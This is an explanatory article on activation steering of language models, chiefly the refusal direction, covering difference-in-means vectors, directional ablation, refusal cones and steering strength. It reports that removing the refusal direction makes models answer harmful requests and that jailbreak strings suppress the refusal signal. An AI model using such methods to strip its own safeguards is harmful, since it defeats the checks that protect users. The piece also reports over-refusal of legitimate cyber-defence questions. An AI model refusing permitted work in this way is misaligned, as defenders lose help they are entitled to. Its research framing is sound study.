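# Adjusting the strength of a language model's trained dispositions with activation steering

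## What steering changes inside a language model

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model generates an answer, a separate program alters some of the numbers the model computes, usually by adding the same list of numbers at one stage of the computation for every new piece of text. The model's weights, which are the parameters set during training, don't change, so turning the program off restores the original behaviour. Researchers mostly use the method to adjust dispositions, which are tendencies the model acquired in training, such as refusing harmful requests or agreeing with the user.

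Suppose a developer runs an assistant for people who defend company networks. After a malicious attachment turns up on a colleague's laptop, a user asks how such attachments hide from antivirus software, and the assistant refuses to answer. The developer wants the assistant to be more willing to answer questions like this one without becoming less cautious about anything else.

Defenders do run into such refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, so every request was legitimate. Three models refused 12.2% of requests overall, with the open-source model refusing 6.6% and the safety-focused one 19.5%. Prompts with words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 2.72 times as often as equivalent prompts without them (30.5% against 11.2%), even where the user had explicit authorisation. Most refusals probably came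 from prompts without these words, though. If those two groups make up the whole set, only about one prompt in twenty contained such a word, and prompts without one accounted for roughly seven refusals in eight.

### How often a behaviour appears and how much a value counts

The developer's wish involves how often the assistant refuses and how much weight it gives to caution when caution conflicts with being useful. These two quantities are easy to confuse.

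An invented rule shows the difference between them. Suppose an assistant refuses whenever w × harm is greater than benefit, where harm and benefit are its own estimates and w is the weight of caution. (Nobody has shown that a language model computes anything this simple.) Let w be 4. The attachment question has an estimated harm of 2 and benefit of 6, so the assistant refuses because 4 × 2 = 8, which is more than 6. Another user asks for a scanning tool that would help an intruder nearly as much as a defender, with an estimated harm of 5 and benefit of 12. The assistant refuses this request too, because 4 × 5 = 20, which is more than 12.

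Halving w to 2 makes the assistant answer the attachment question (4 against 6), but also hand over the scanner (10 against 12). If the developer instead leaves w at 4 and corrects the estimate of harm for the attachment question from 2 to 1, the assistant answers that question and still withholds the scanner. A developer who tested only attachment questions would see the same result from both repairs, although only halving w made the assistant less cautious.

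*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers write this kind of trade-off down. The framework rates a request by its technical content on five scales, among them how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Anyone can look up how much weight a written policy gives to caution, but experimenters have to infer that weight in a trained model from its behaviour.

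Steering studies usually measure how often a model shows a behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) steered Meta's Llama 2 Chat models and recorded the average probability that a model gave to the answer matching a behaviour, over 50 multiple-choice questions. One of the behaviours was corrigibility, roughly a willingness to accept changes that people want to make to the model. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the average was 0.45 with the steering vector subtracted, 0.57 without steering, and 0.83 with the vector added. Steering clearly changed how often the model favoured the corrigible answer, but these results don't show whether the steered model would give up more of something else to accept correction, which is what giving corrigibility more weight would mean.

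### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. It starts by turning each token into a long list of numbers. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, the OpenAI model that Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used for their early steering experiments in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*.

The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part does further computation on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the list; each computes something from it and adds the result. Leaving out some normalisation steps, one layer does this to the list h of a given token:

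h_mid = h + attention(h and the lists of the tokens before it)

h_next = h_mid + MLP(h_mid)

This running sum is the residual stream. An activation is the stream's value for one token at one layer, so a model with 40 layers computes at least 40 activations for each token. The model converts the final layer's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

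Steering alters the activations a model computes for each prompt and leaves its weights, which are the same for every prompt, unchanged. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If a program adds a vector to the stream at layer 13, every later layer therefore reads a sum that contains the vector, unless some layer adds something that cancels it.

A list of 1,600 numbers describes a point in a space with 1,600 axes, just as a list of two numbers describes a point on a sheet of paper. Lengths, angles and directions work the same way in both spaces, so a two-dimensional example can illustrate the 1,600-dimensional case.

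### Finding a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that a program adds to activations, or subtracts from them, to change a behaviour. The commonest way to find one is difference-in-means. Run the model on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that do not, record the activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(with) − mean(without)

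The choice of examples matters a lot because v includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the developer compared refused questions about malware with answered questions about cooking, her vector would represent the subject of computing as well as refusal. Panickssery and colleagues controlled for this by using pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end, where one letter stands for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. Whatever the two prompts share cancels in the subtraction, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the remaining noise.

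In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used difference-in-means to find a refusal direction, a steering vector computed by subtracting a model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. Adding this vector makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. The researchers note that the direction of such a vector shows how the two means differ, while its length shows how far apart they are.

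### Adding the vector and removing a component

To strengthen a behaviour, add a multiple of v to the activation h:

h' = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. Too small a value has no visible effect, and too large a value ruins the text.

Directional ablation does something else. It finds how much of h lies along v and takes exactly that much out, which leaves a component of zero:

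h' = h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

The dot product h·v multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Ablation is the same as addition with a negative α that is recalculated for each activation.

Suppose activations had only two entries. The average activation is (4, 1) over examples with the behaviour and (1, 1) over examples without it. Subtracting gives v = (3, 0), so the behaviour lies entirely along the first axis. A new prompt produces the activation h = (1.2, 0.7). Since h·v is 3.6 and v·v is 9, the ablation formula subtracts 0.4v, which is (1.2, 0).

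| Operation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | (1.2, 0.7) | (1.2, 0.7) |
| Addition, α = 0.5 | (1.2, 0.7) + (1.5, 0) | (2.7, 0.7) |
| Addition, α = 1 | (1.2, 0.7) + (3, 0) | (4.2, 0.7) |
| Directional ablation | (1.2, 0.7) − (1.2, 0) | (0, 0.7) |

With α = 1, the activation lands close to 4 on the first axis, the average for examples with the behaviour. Ablation sets this component to 0, which is below the average of 1 for examples without the behaviour, so it overshoots the neutral value. If another prompt had started at −0.5, ablation would have increased the component.

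Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) make this objection in general form in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*. They argue that zero is not a meaningful default because typical activations lie far from it and because most behaviours are usually present in a model to some degree. Their correction replaces the component with that of the "without" average, which gives (1, 0.7) in the example. Adding αv then puts the component at the average without the behaviour when α = 0 and at the average with it when α = 1, whatever its value was for the original prompt.

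The correction made a visible difference in one of their models, a recurrent network called Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, where plain ablation produced nonsense and the corrected version produced coherent text. This is a single case, and Arditi and colleagues found that plain ablation controlled refusal across 13 ordinary chat models. Erasing to zero evidently disrupts the output of at least one network but not of some others, perhaps because networks differ in how far from zero their activations usually lie.

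Addition and ablation also depend on different properties of v. Replacing (3, 0) with (6, 0) would double the effect of every α but would not change the result of ablation, which uses only the direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, observe that Arditi and colleagues use one vector in both ways and count both results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues find neither operation invalid, but they object that the two rest on different assumptions about what the "direction" is and that researchers seldom state those assumptions.

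A developer can't judge how strongly a model is being steered from α alone, because the effect also depends on the vector's length. An α of 2 with a long vector may change the activations more than an α of 10 with a short one.

The operations also differ in where they act. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at one layer, at every token. Panickssery and colleagues also chose one layer but steered only the tokens after the user's prompt. For ablation, Arditi and colleagues intervened at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise write the component back into the residual stream. Activation capping is milder and changes the component only when it falls outside a set range, moving it back within that range.

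### Where the method came from

Vector arithmetic was used before chat models existed. In word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Researchers working on image generators found a direction that corresponded to smiling. The first attempts to steer text used more complicated methods. A 2020 system used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations, and work from 2022 ran an optimisation search for each new steering vector.

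Turner and colleagues compute a steering vector without a search. Their method, activation addition, subtracts the activations for one short prompt, such as "Hate", from those for another, such as "Love". It multiplies the difference by a strength setting and adds the result to the activations while the model reads a new prompt. When they steered GPT-2-XL with a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Panickssery and colleagues considered the single pair a weakness because the technique did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Their own method, contrastive activation addition, averages the differences over many pairs, and they applied it to seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy.

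Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, independently developed a similar method while studying truthfulness. They trained simple classifiers on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units inside each attention layer, and found that a classifier using a single head could separate true from false answers with 83.3% accuracy. In LLaMA 7B, such classifiers were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. The researchers then shifted the activations of only the most informative heads, in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones, and set the size of the shift in standard deviations. In Alpaca, a model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned from LLaMA, this raised truthfulness on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%.

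A model could avoid stating any falsehoods on that benchmark by answering every question with "I have no comment." Li and colleagues therefore used a score that multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, and they still found that steering harder toward truthfulness made the model somewhat less helpful. The developer faces a similar problem, because a security assistant that rarely says anything dangerous could simply be evading questions.

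Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the wider field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading, which finds where a concept shows in the activations, and control, which changes it. Their basic operations include both adding a vector and removing a component. They also set out four levels of evidence for a direction: it correlates with a concept, pushing along it changes behaviour, removing it impairs the behaviour, and restoring it after removal brings the behaviour back. Only the last two help show whether the direction is necessary or sufficient. They warn that a direction good for reading may be poor for control.

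The basic method has hardly changed since. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) define their steering vector as the same difference of two averages and add it with the same coefficient α. They illustrate this with safe and malicious prompts about code.

### The assumption underneath

Activation steering assumes that a behaviour corresponds to a straight line through activation space, so that moving along the line produces more or less of the behaviour. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and found that many of them use the hypothesis to justify linear methods without testing it.

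The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent every feature as a direction, is false. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, and some place numbers on a spiral. A fixed vector works poorly on such shapes, since the vector that moves Monday to Thursday would move Thursday off the circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost certainly true, but nobody can refute it because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a named model, layer, feature and set of test data. Existing theory gives steering limited support, because its guarantees cover only the last layer, while steering tends to work best in the middle layers.

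If adding v makes a model refuse more, that result holds whatever shape refusal has in activation space. A failed test of linearity would weaken the reason to expect the same result on another model or another kind of prompt, and it would mean that a non-linear method might do better.

Lee and colleagues also describe an experiment on a small model trained on Othello moves. Linear classifiers trained on its activations were only 62% to 75% accurate at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model represented pieces relative to whose turn it was, rather than by color as the researchers had first assumed. A developer who sorts examples into "refused" and "answered" is likewise guessing which categories the model uses, and the resulting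 vector may represent the wording of a refusal, the apparent danger of a request or the strength of the model's caution.

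## The refusal direction

The developer's obvious first choice is the refusal direction, a single vector per model that Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 can switch refusal on and off. Other researchers have since found many more vectors that do this, and the evidence about what any of them represents is mixed. This matters to the developer because changing whether the model refuses is different from changing how harmful it judges a request to be.

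### One vector in each of thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful instructions from publicly available safety test sets and 128 harmless ones from Stanford's Alpaca dataset of everyday instructions.

For each model, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer and at each chat-template token after the user's message. These tokens are fixed markers that show the model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. When the model reaches them, it has processed the whole request and is about to answer. This produced many candidate vectors, and the researchers used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions to choose the one that was best at both causing and preventing refusal while changing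 other behaviour least.

To induce refusal, they added the chosen vector at full length (α = 1) while each model answered 100 other harmless Alpaca requests. Chat models rarely refuse such requests, but these models did when the vector was added. Gemma 7B, asked for three benefits of yoga, declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the component along the vector made models that had refused nearly all harmful requests much more willing to answer them.

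Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This search can't distinguish coherent answers from rambling ones, so they also ran a classifier that rates text as safe or unsafe. Free-form answers are a harder test than multiple-choice questions. The researchers note that the refusal vector Panickssery and colleagues computed from multiple-choice answers worked on multiple-choice questions but not on longer text.

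Removing the direction had little effect on scores on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). In the largest model of each family, no score moved by more than 1.5 points, and some rose. But accuracy on TruthfulQA fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest models. The researchers point out that this benchmark covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the topics models refuse. Removing the direction may also make a model less likely to reject a false premise.

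### What "necessary and sufficient" means

Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary for refusal because a model stops refusing harmful requests when this component is removed. They call it sufficient because adding the vector makes the model refuse even when the request gives no reason to. Both claims rest on interventions, so they are stronger than a finding that the component is larger when a model refuses.

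Showing that one direction is necessary or sufficient for refusal doesn't rule out other directions that are too. Arditi and colleagues present their work as an existence proof and warn that it may not carry over to larger or proprietary models.

The two claims also don't establish what the vector represents. The researchers call it the "refusal direction" because of what it does, and they accept that it might represent harm, danger or something with no simple name. Their examples can't show which, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The difference between the averages therefore reflects both how harmful a request is and whether the model refuses it.

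A third gap is that the main experiments don't test intermediate strengths. They compare an unsteered model with one whose component along the refusal direction is set to zero and one that has the whole vector added. A disposition that could only be on or off would give the same results, so they don't show what adding half the vector would do.

### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues kept one vector per model. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, went looking for others. They began by writing down two properties that a refusal direction should have:

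- Monotonic scaling: the more of the vector someone adds, the more likely the model is to refuse.
- Surgical ablation: removing the vector ends refusals of harmful requests and leaves answers to harmless ones as they were.

A dial needs at least monotonic scaling, but this is a weak requirement because a response that barely rises, then jumps, then barely rises again also satisfies it.

The researchers found the vector with gradient descent, the method used to train language models, instead of by subtracting averages. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until it had both properties as far as possible, keeping the model's weights fixed. They ran this search on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

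Adding the resulting vectors induced refusal more reliably than adding difference-in-means vectors. On XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous and 200 dangerous ones, a model steered with the new vectors also refused more of the dangerous prompts at any given rate of over-refusal. So the choice of vector can change how much over-refusal a developer must accept for a given level of caution.

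The new vectors also reduced the damage to TruthfulQA scores by an average of 40% across seven models. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the difference-in-means vector lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the new vector lowered it only to 56.7. Part of the loss that Arditi and colleagues saw probably came from an imprecise vector, since a different vector could remove refusal with a smaller loss.

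Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several vectors at once. They required the vectors b₁ to bₙ to be perpendicular to one another, and they required every mixture of them to control refusal as well:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

The set of all such mixtures is a cone. With two vectors, it is the wedge between them, and with three, it is like the corner of a room extended outward without end. The λ values can't be negative because subtracting a vector that strengthens refusal would counteract the others. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions. Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so the vector that Arditi and colleagues found in each model is one of many.

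Perpendicular vectors could still belong to a single mechanism. Removing b₁ from an activation doesn't change the component along b₂ at that layer, but later layers process the activation non-linearly, so the component along b₂ may change there. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the component along the other unaffected across the layers. Several refusal directions passed, which the researchers take as evidence that more than one mechanism drives refusal.

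Their method limits this conclusion. The search finds vectors that affect refusal when added or removed, but ordinary prompts may never move activations far along some of them. The researchers also generated the search's target refusals by steering models with the older difference-in-means vector. The new directions are therefore different ways to produce the same kind of refusal, and they don't show whether other kinds work similarly.

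### Harmfulness and refusal

An experiment by Arditi and colleagues suggests that the original vector represents refusal rather than harmfulness. They measured the component along the refusal direction while Qwen 1.8B read harmful requests. The component was large, and it stayed large when they appended random text. When they appended a string designed to defeat refusal, it fell to about the level of harmless requests, even though the requests were as harmful as before. Zou and colleagues had reported that such strings hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are consistent if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, although Arditi and colleagues tested only one string on one model.

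Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested this idea in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the chat template. The model has processed the whole request by both points. They suspected that refusal forms at the template's closing markers, because all three models refused harmful requests less often without them.

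To tell harmfulness from refusal, they needed requests where the two come apart: harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. At each layer they computed the average activation for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. Then they checked which average an exceptional request resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, mean of refused harmful) − cos(h, mean of answered harmless)

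Here cos is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A positive s groups the request with the harmful requests that the model refused.

| Exceptional request | At the end of the request, it resembles | At the end of the template, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | refused harmful requests | answered harmless requests |
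| Harmless but refused | answered harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, activations group by how harmful the request is, but by the end of the template they group by whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

Zhao and colleagues next computed a harmfulness direction by difference-in-means at the end of the request. Adding it made models refuse, just as adding the refusal direction did, so refusal rates alone couldn't distinguish the two. They therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. For a harmless request, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, the correct reply is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply to an affirmative one such as "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

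This test shows that the two vectors do different things, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm intact. "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so a vector that pushes a model toward refusing could produce that word whatever the model's judgement was.

Better evidence comes from changes to refusal that didn't involve steering. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal) weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the representation of harmfulness. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed that representation. It could still be used to detect unsafe requests as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a model Meta trained for that job.

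If refusal can change while the estimate of harm stays the same, a refusal dial may alter only what a model does with its estimate. The invented rule about the security assistant shows the consequence. The assistant refuses when w × harm is greater than benefit, with w set to 4. Steering along the refusal direction might change neither w nor the estimate of harm, and simply add a constant k:

refuse when w × harm + k is greater than benefit

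If k is −3, the assistant now answers the question about attachments, because 8 − 3 = 5, which is less than the benefit of 6. It still withholds the scanning tool, because 20 − 3 = 17, which is more than 12. With k = −9 it would hand over the scanner too. As k falls, the requests it had narrowly refused get through first. Harm still counts four times as much as benefit, so the assistant refuses less without giving harm any less weight.

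This account may also explain over-refusal. When models refused harmless requests, their estimate of harm at the end of the request was still low, which suggests that the error arose between the estimate and the decision. A developer could use the estimate to decide when to relax refusal, as conditional steering does. The account also gives reason to doubt that Gemma's warning about yoga shows that the vector had changed its estimate of harm. The vector may have caused the refusal, and Gemma may then have produced the warning as a plausible reason for it. Zhao and colleagues didn't study Gemma, so this remains a guess.

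### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful at all, for example when a user asks about a document without supplying it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of non-compliance. Seven concern content: general safety, crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, a second set of safety requests, and the dangerous prompts in XSTest. The other four concern requests that a model can't sensibly fulfil:

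- Incomplete requests leave out information the model needs.
- Indeterminate requests have no answer that anyone could establish.
- Unsupported requests exceed the model's abilities, such as transcribing a recording.
- Humanising requests treat the model as a person with a body or a past.

For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 that it should answer. Fresh samples from the same category gave almost the same vector, with average cosine similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99, so differences between categories are unlikely to be sampling noise.

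In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between vectors from different categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was highest for crime and hate speech (0.92) and lowest for incomplete requests and XSTest (−0.06). The median was about 0.73 for pairs among the seven content categories and about 0.44 for pairs of one content category and one unfulfillable category.

Two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of axes are nearly perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, means these vectors have a lot in common. Some of the overlap comes from the design, because ten of the 11 vectors were computed by subtracting an average over harmless prompts drawn from the same pool.

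Another of their comparisons is hard to square with the results of Zhao and colleagues. The usual refusal vector is the average for refused harmful prompts minus the average for answered harmless ones. It is also the sum of two differences:

(refused harmful − refused harmless) + (refused harmless − answered harmless)

The first difference compares harmful and harmless prompts that the model refuses, and the second compares harmful prompts it refuses with harmful prompts it complies with. If the usual vector mainly represented refusal, it should resemble the second difference. Joad and colleagues found that the two had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.10, and concluded that the usual vector is specific to the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts and isn't a general axis of refusal. They measured this in Gemma, one token before the end of the template, whereas Zhao and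 colleagues studied other models at the last token. The name "refusal direction" may therefore fit some models and tokens better than others.

### Adding the eleven vectors

Joad and colleagues then steered the model with each vector on the same 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless. Without steering, the model had refused 50 of each and answered the other 50. The WildGuard classifier judged whether each steered response was a refusal. In a separate check, it agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 96.3% of responses, compared with 90.0% for searching for stock phrases, the method earlier studies relied on.

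The next table gives the share of harmless prompts that Gemma refused at four steering strengths. The last column gives the most common reason for refusal, according to another language model that classified 25 steered responses per vector.

| Category of the vector | α = 10 | α = 30 | α = 60 | α = 100 | Most common ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.88 | unclear request (76%) |
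| Indeterminate | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.90 | inability (92%) |
| Unsupported | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.96 | inability (100%) |
| Humanising | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.97 | inability (100%) |
| General safety | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 | safety or ethics (100%) |
| Second safety set | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | safety or ethics (56%) |
| Crime | 0.22 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | safety or ethics (88%) |
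| Hate speech | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 | safety or ethics (72%) |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 | safety or ethics (100%) |
| Unqualified advice | 0.29 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | safety or ethics (100%) |
| XSTest | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 | safety or ethics (60%) |

All 11 vectors increased refusal of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. At α = 10, Gemma already refused 89% to 97% of the harmful prompts, which left little room for improvement. Raising α from 10 to 100 with the humanising vector increased refusal of harmful prompts from 95% to 100%, and refusal of harmless prompts, which made up about half of the set, from 24% to 97%. Llama showed the same pattern at much smaller values of α, with most vectors producing near-total refusal at 2.5.

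The figures for low strengths call for some caution because unsteered Gemma should, by design, refuse half of the harmless prompts, yet the refusal rate at α = 10 is much lower for every vector. This problem affects comparisons with the unsteered model but not those between different strengths.

The vectors differed much more in how they made the model refuse. When asked for help robbing an elderly woman, Gemma steered with the humanising vector replied that it was an AI and couldn't act in the real world. It claimed not to understand when steered with the vector for incomplete requests, and condemned the request as immoral when steered with the one for inappropriate topics. The first two replies give the user a misleading reason, since an unsteered model would refuse because the act is wrong.

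This effect on style was weaker in the other two models. When Llama was steered with the humanising vector, safety was the most common reason given for refusing, but it appeared in only 48% of responses. When Qwen 7B was steered with the vector for incomplete requests, it failed to refuse 60% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused, so at least one vector in one model didn't work as a control on refusal.

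### Removing them

The vectors differed more clearly when the researchers removed a direction instead of adding one. Removing a single direction computed from safety prompts lowered refusal to near zero in most of the content categories. In the four unfulfillable categories, Gemma still declined between 34% and 45% of the prompts it had declined before, so some refusals evidently don't depend on the safety direction. Llama and Qwen mostly refused the same prompts at similar or somewhat lower rates, with a minimum of 11% for Llama on incomplete requests. The comparison is less reliable for these two models because the researchers had chosen the prompts by what Gemma refused.

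Joad and colleagues also removed the vectors for individual categories, one at a time, and tested the models on prompts from all 11 categories. In Gemma, most of the removals had almost no effect, although adding vectors built in the same way had produced near-total refusal. In Arditi and colleagues' terms, these vectors are sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Removing a direction averaged over more varied prompts had a much broader effect, but the result depended on which prompts were averaged.

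### Shared features and features for style

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find out why such different vectors behave so similarly when added. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in activation space. They took their autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, from a public collection for Gemma 2 9B.

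For every feature, the researchers measured how often it was active on refused harmful prompts and subtracted how often it was active on answered harmless ones. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features with the largest differences at each of three layers. Any two categories shared at least 731 features, and several hundred features, which the researchers call a core, appeared on all 11 lists. A longer tail of features appeared on only one or a few lists, and many of these fit a particular subject or style, such as legal disclaimers or short statements of confusion. The tail grew with depth in some categories. For example, the list for incomplete requests had 16 features that appeared on no other list at layer 9 and 106 at layer 31.

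To test whether these features influence behaviour, Joad and colleagues averaged the directions of the highest-ranked ones and steered with the result. In Gemma, refusal and over-refusal again rose together, while randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects. The results for Llama were less consistent. At the strongest setting, the vector built from its crime features made it refuse 98% of harmless prompts but only 59% of harmful ones.

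The 11 vectors have similar effects because each contains a large portion of the shared core. Adding any of them activates the features that lead to refusal, and the tail influences the wording. The labels of individual features are less reliable. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label each feature from the prompts that activated it most. GPT-4 labeled one feature "Malware and doxxing requests" on the crime prompts, but gave it a label about translating or transcribing attached media on the unsupported ones. A developer who turned down this feature to change only how her assistant responds to malware requests could also change how it handles missing attachments.

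### Why many directions act like one knob

Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal involves many directions, and Joad and colleagues found that adding any of 11 vectors had nearly the same effect. These results are compatible because a model can represent many reasons for refusing and still combine them into one decision.

Suppose a model computes a refusal score w·h from its activation h and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Steering with a vector v changes the score to

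w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Steering adds the same amount, α(w·v), to every request's score, so the order of the requests stays the same. Any vector with a positive w·v that raises the refusal rate on harmful prompts to a given level therefore produces the same over-refusal. Vectors differ only in how much they raise the score per unit of α, which would explain why the vectors for unfulfillable requests needed higher settings in Gemma.

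A small example also reproduces the results of removing the refusal direction. In it, the first entry of an activation measures danger, the second measures missing information, and the model refuses when their sum is more than 4.

| Request | Unsteered | Add 3 to danger | Add 3 to missing information | Set danger to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and complete (1, 1) | 2, answers | 5, refuses | 5, refuses | 1, answers |
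| Dangerous (5, 1) | 6, refuses | 9, refuses | 9, refuses | 1, answers |
| Missing information (1, 5) | 6, refuses | 9, refuses | 9, refuses | 5, refuses |

The two steering vectors are perpendicular, yet adding either one leads to the same decisions. The harmless request moves to (4, 1) in one case and (1, 4) in the other, so a later layer that determines the wording could still produce a different reason for refusing. With danger set to zero, the model stops refusing the dangerous request but still refuses when information is missing. Joad and colleagues found a similar result when they removed the safety direction.

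One way real models differ from this picture is that the same vector raises some requests' scores more than others. This matters to the developer because it allows one vector to offer a better trade-off between refusal and over-refusal than another. The vectors that Wollschläger and colleagues found by gradient descent did offer a better trade-off on XSTest, which would be impossible if steering raised every score by the same amount.

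## How behaviour changes as steering strength rises

The main refusal experiments tested only the extremes. The developer wants her assistant's behaviour to fall between them, so she needs to know how each increase in α affects its behaviour and text quality.

In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct toward concepts such as truthfulness, humour and creativity, trying 31 strengths for each set-up. The share of answers that showed a concept at first changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength α, then levelled off once nearly all or nearly none of the answers showed it. The text also got worse, and the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, grew roughly with α². The researchers assumed both shapes when they fitted curves to noisy results,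 so they didn't test them independently.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues have since derived both shapes mathematically and found where the second one stops holding.

### A model simple enough to solve

Their theory replaces the language model with a much simpler one. They divide the vocabulary into non-overlapping groups, each standing for a concept. One group might hold the words of a refusal and another the words of a helpful answer. Every prompt contains tokens from only one group, and a token is more likely to follow a prompt from its own group than a prompt from another group.

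The simplified model stores one activation for each prompt and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token. It exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total to get probabilities. It has no layers or attention. The researchers assume perfect training, meaning these probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the training data. They acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of words.

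In return, they get an exact formula. Multiplying by a matrix is a linear step, so adding αv to the activation adds α × M to a token's score, where M depends on the token but not on the prompt. For a difference-in-means vector, M is the token's average log probability after prompts with the concept minus its average log probability after prompts without it. Exponentiating turns this addition into a multiplication:

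new probability of a token = p × exp(αM) ÷ (the sum of p × exp(αM) over all tokens)

Suppose an answer could begin with one of only three tokens, and the steering vector represents refusal. "Sure" has a probability of 90% and an M of −2, "Sorry" has 8% and an M of 2, and "Illegal" has 2% and an M of 3.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 90% | 52% | 11% | under 1% | under 1% |
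| "Sorry" | 8% | 34% | 53% | 35% | 17% |
| "Illegal" | 2% | 14% | 36% | 65% | 83% |
| Either refusal word | 10% | 48% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

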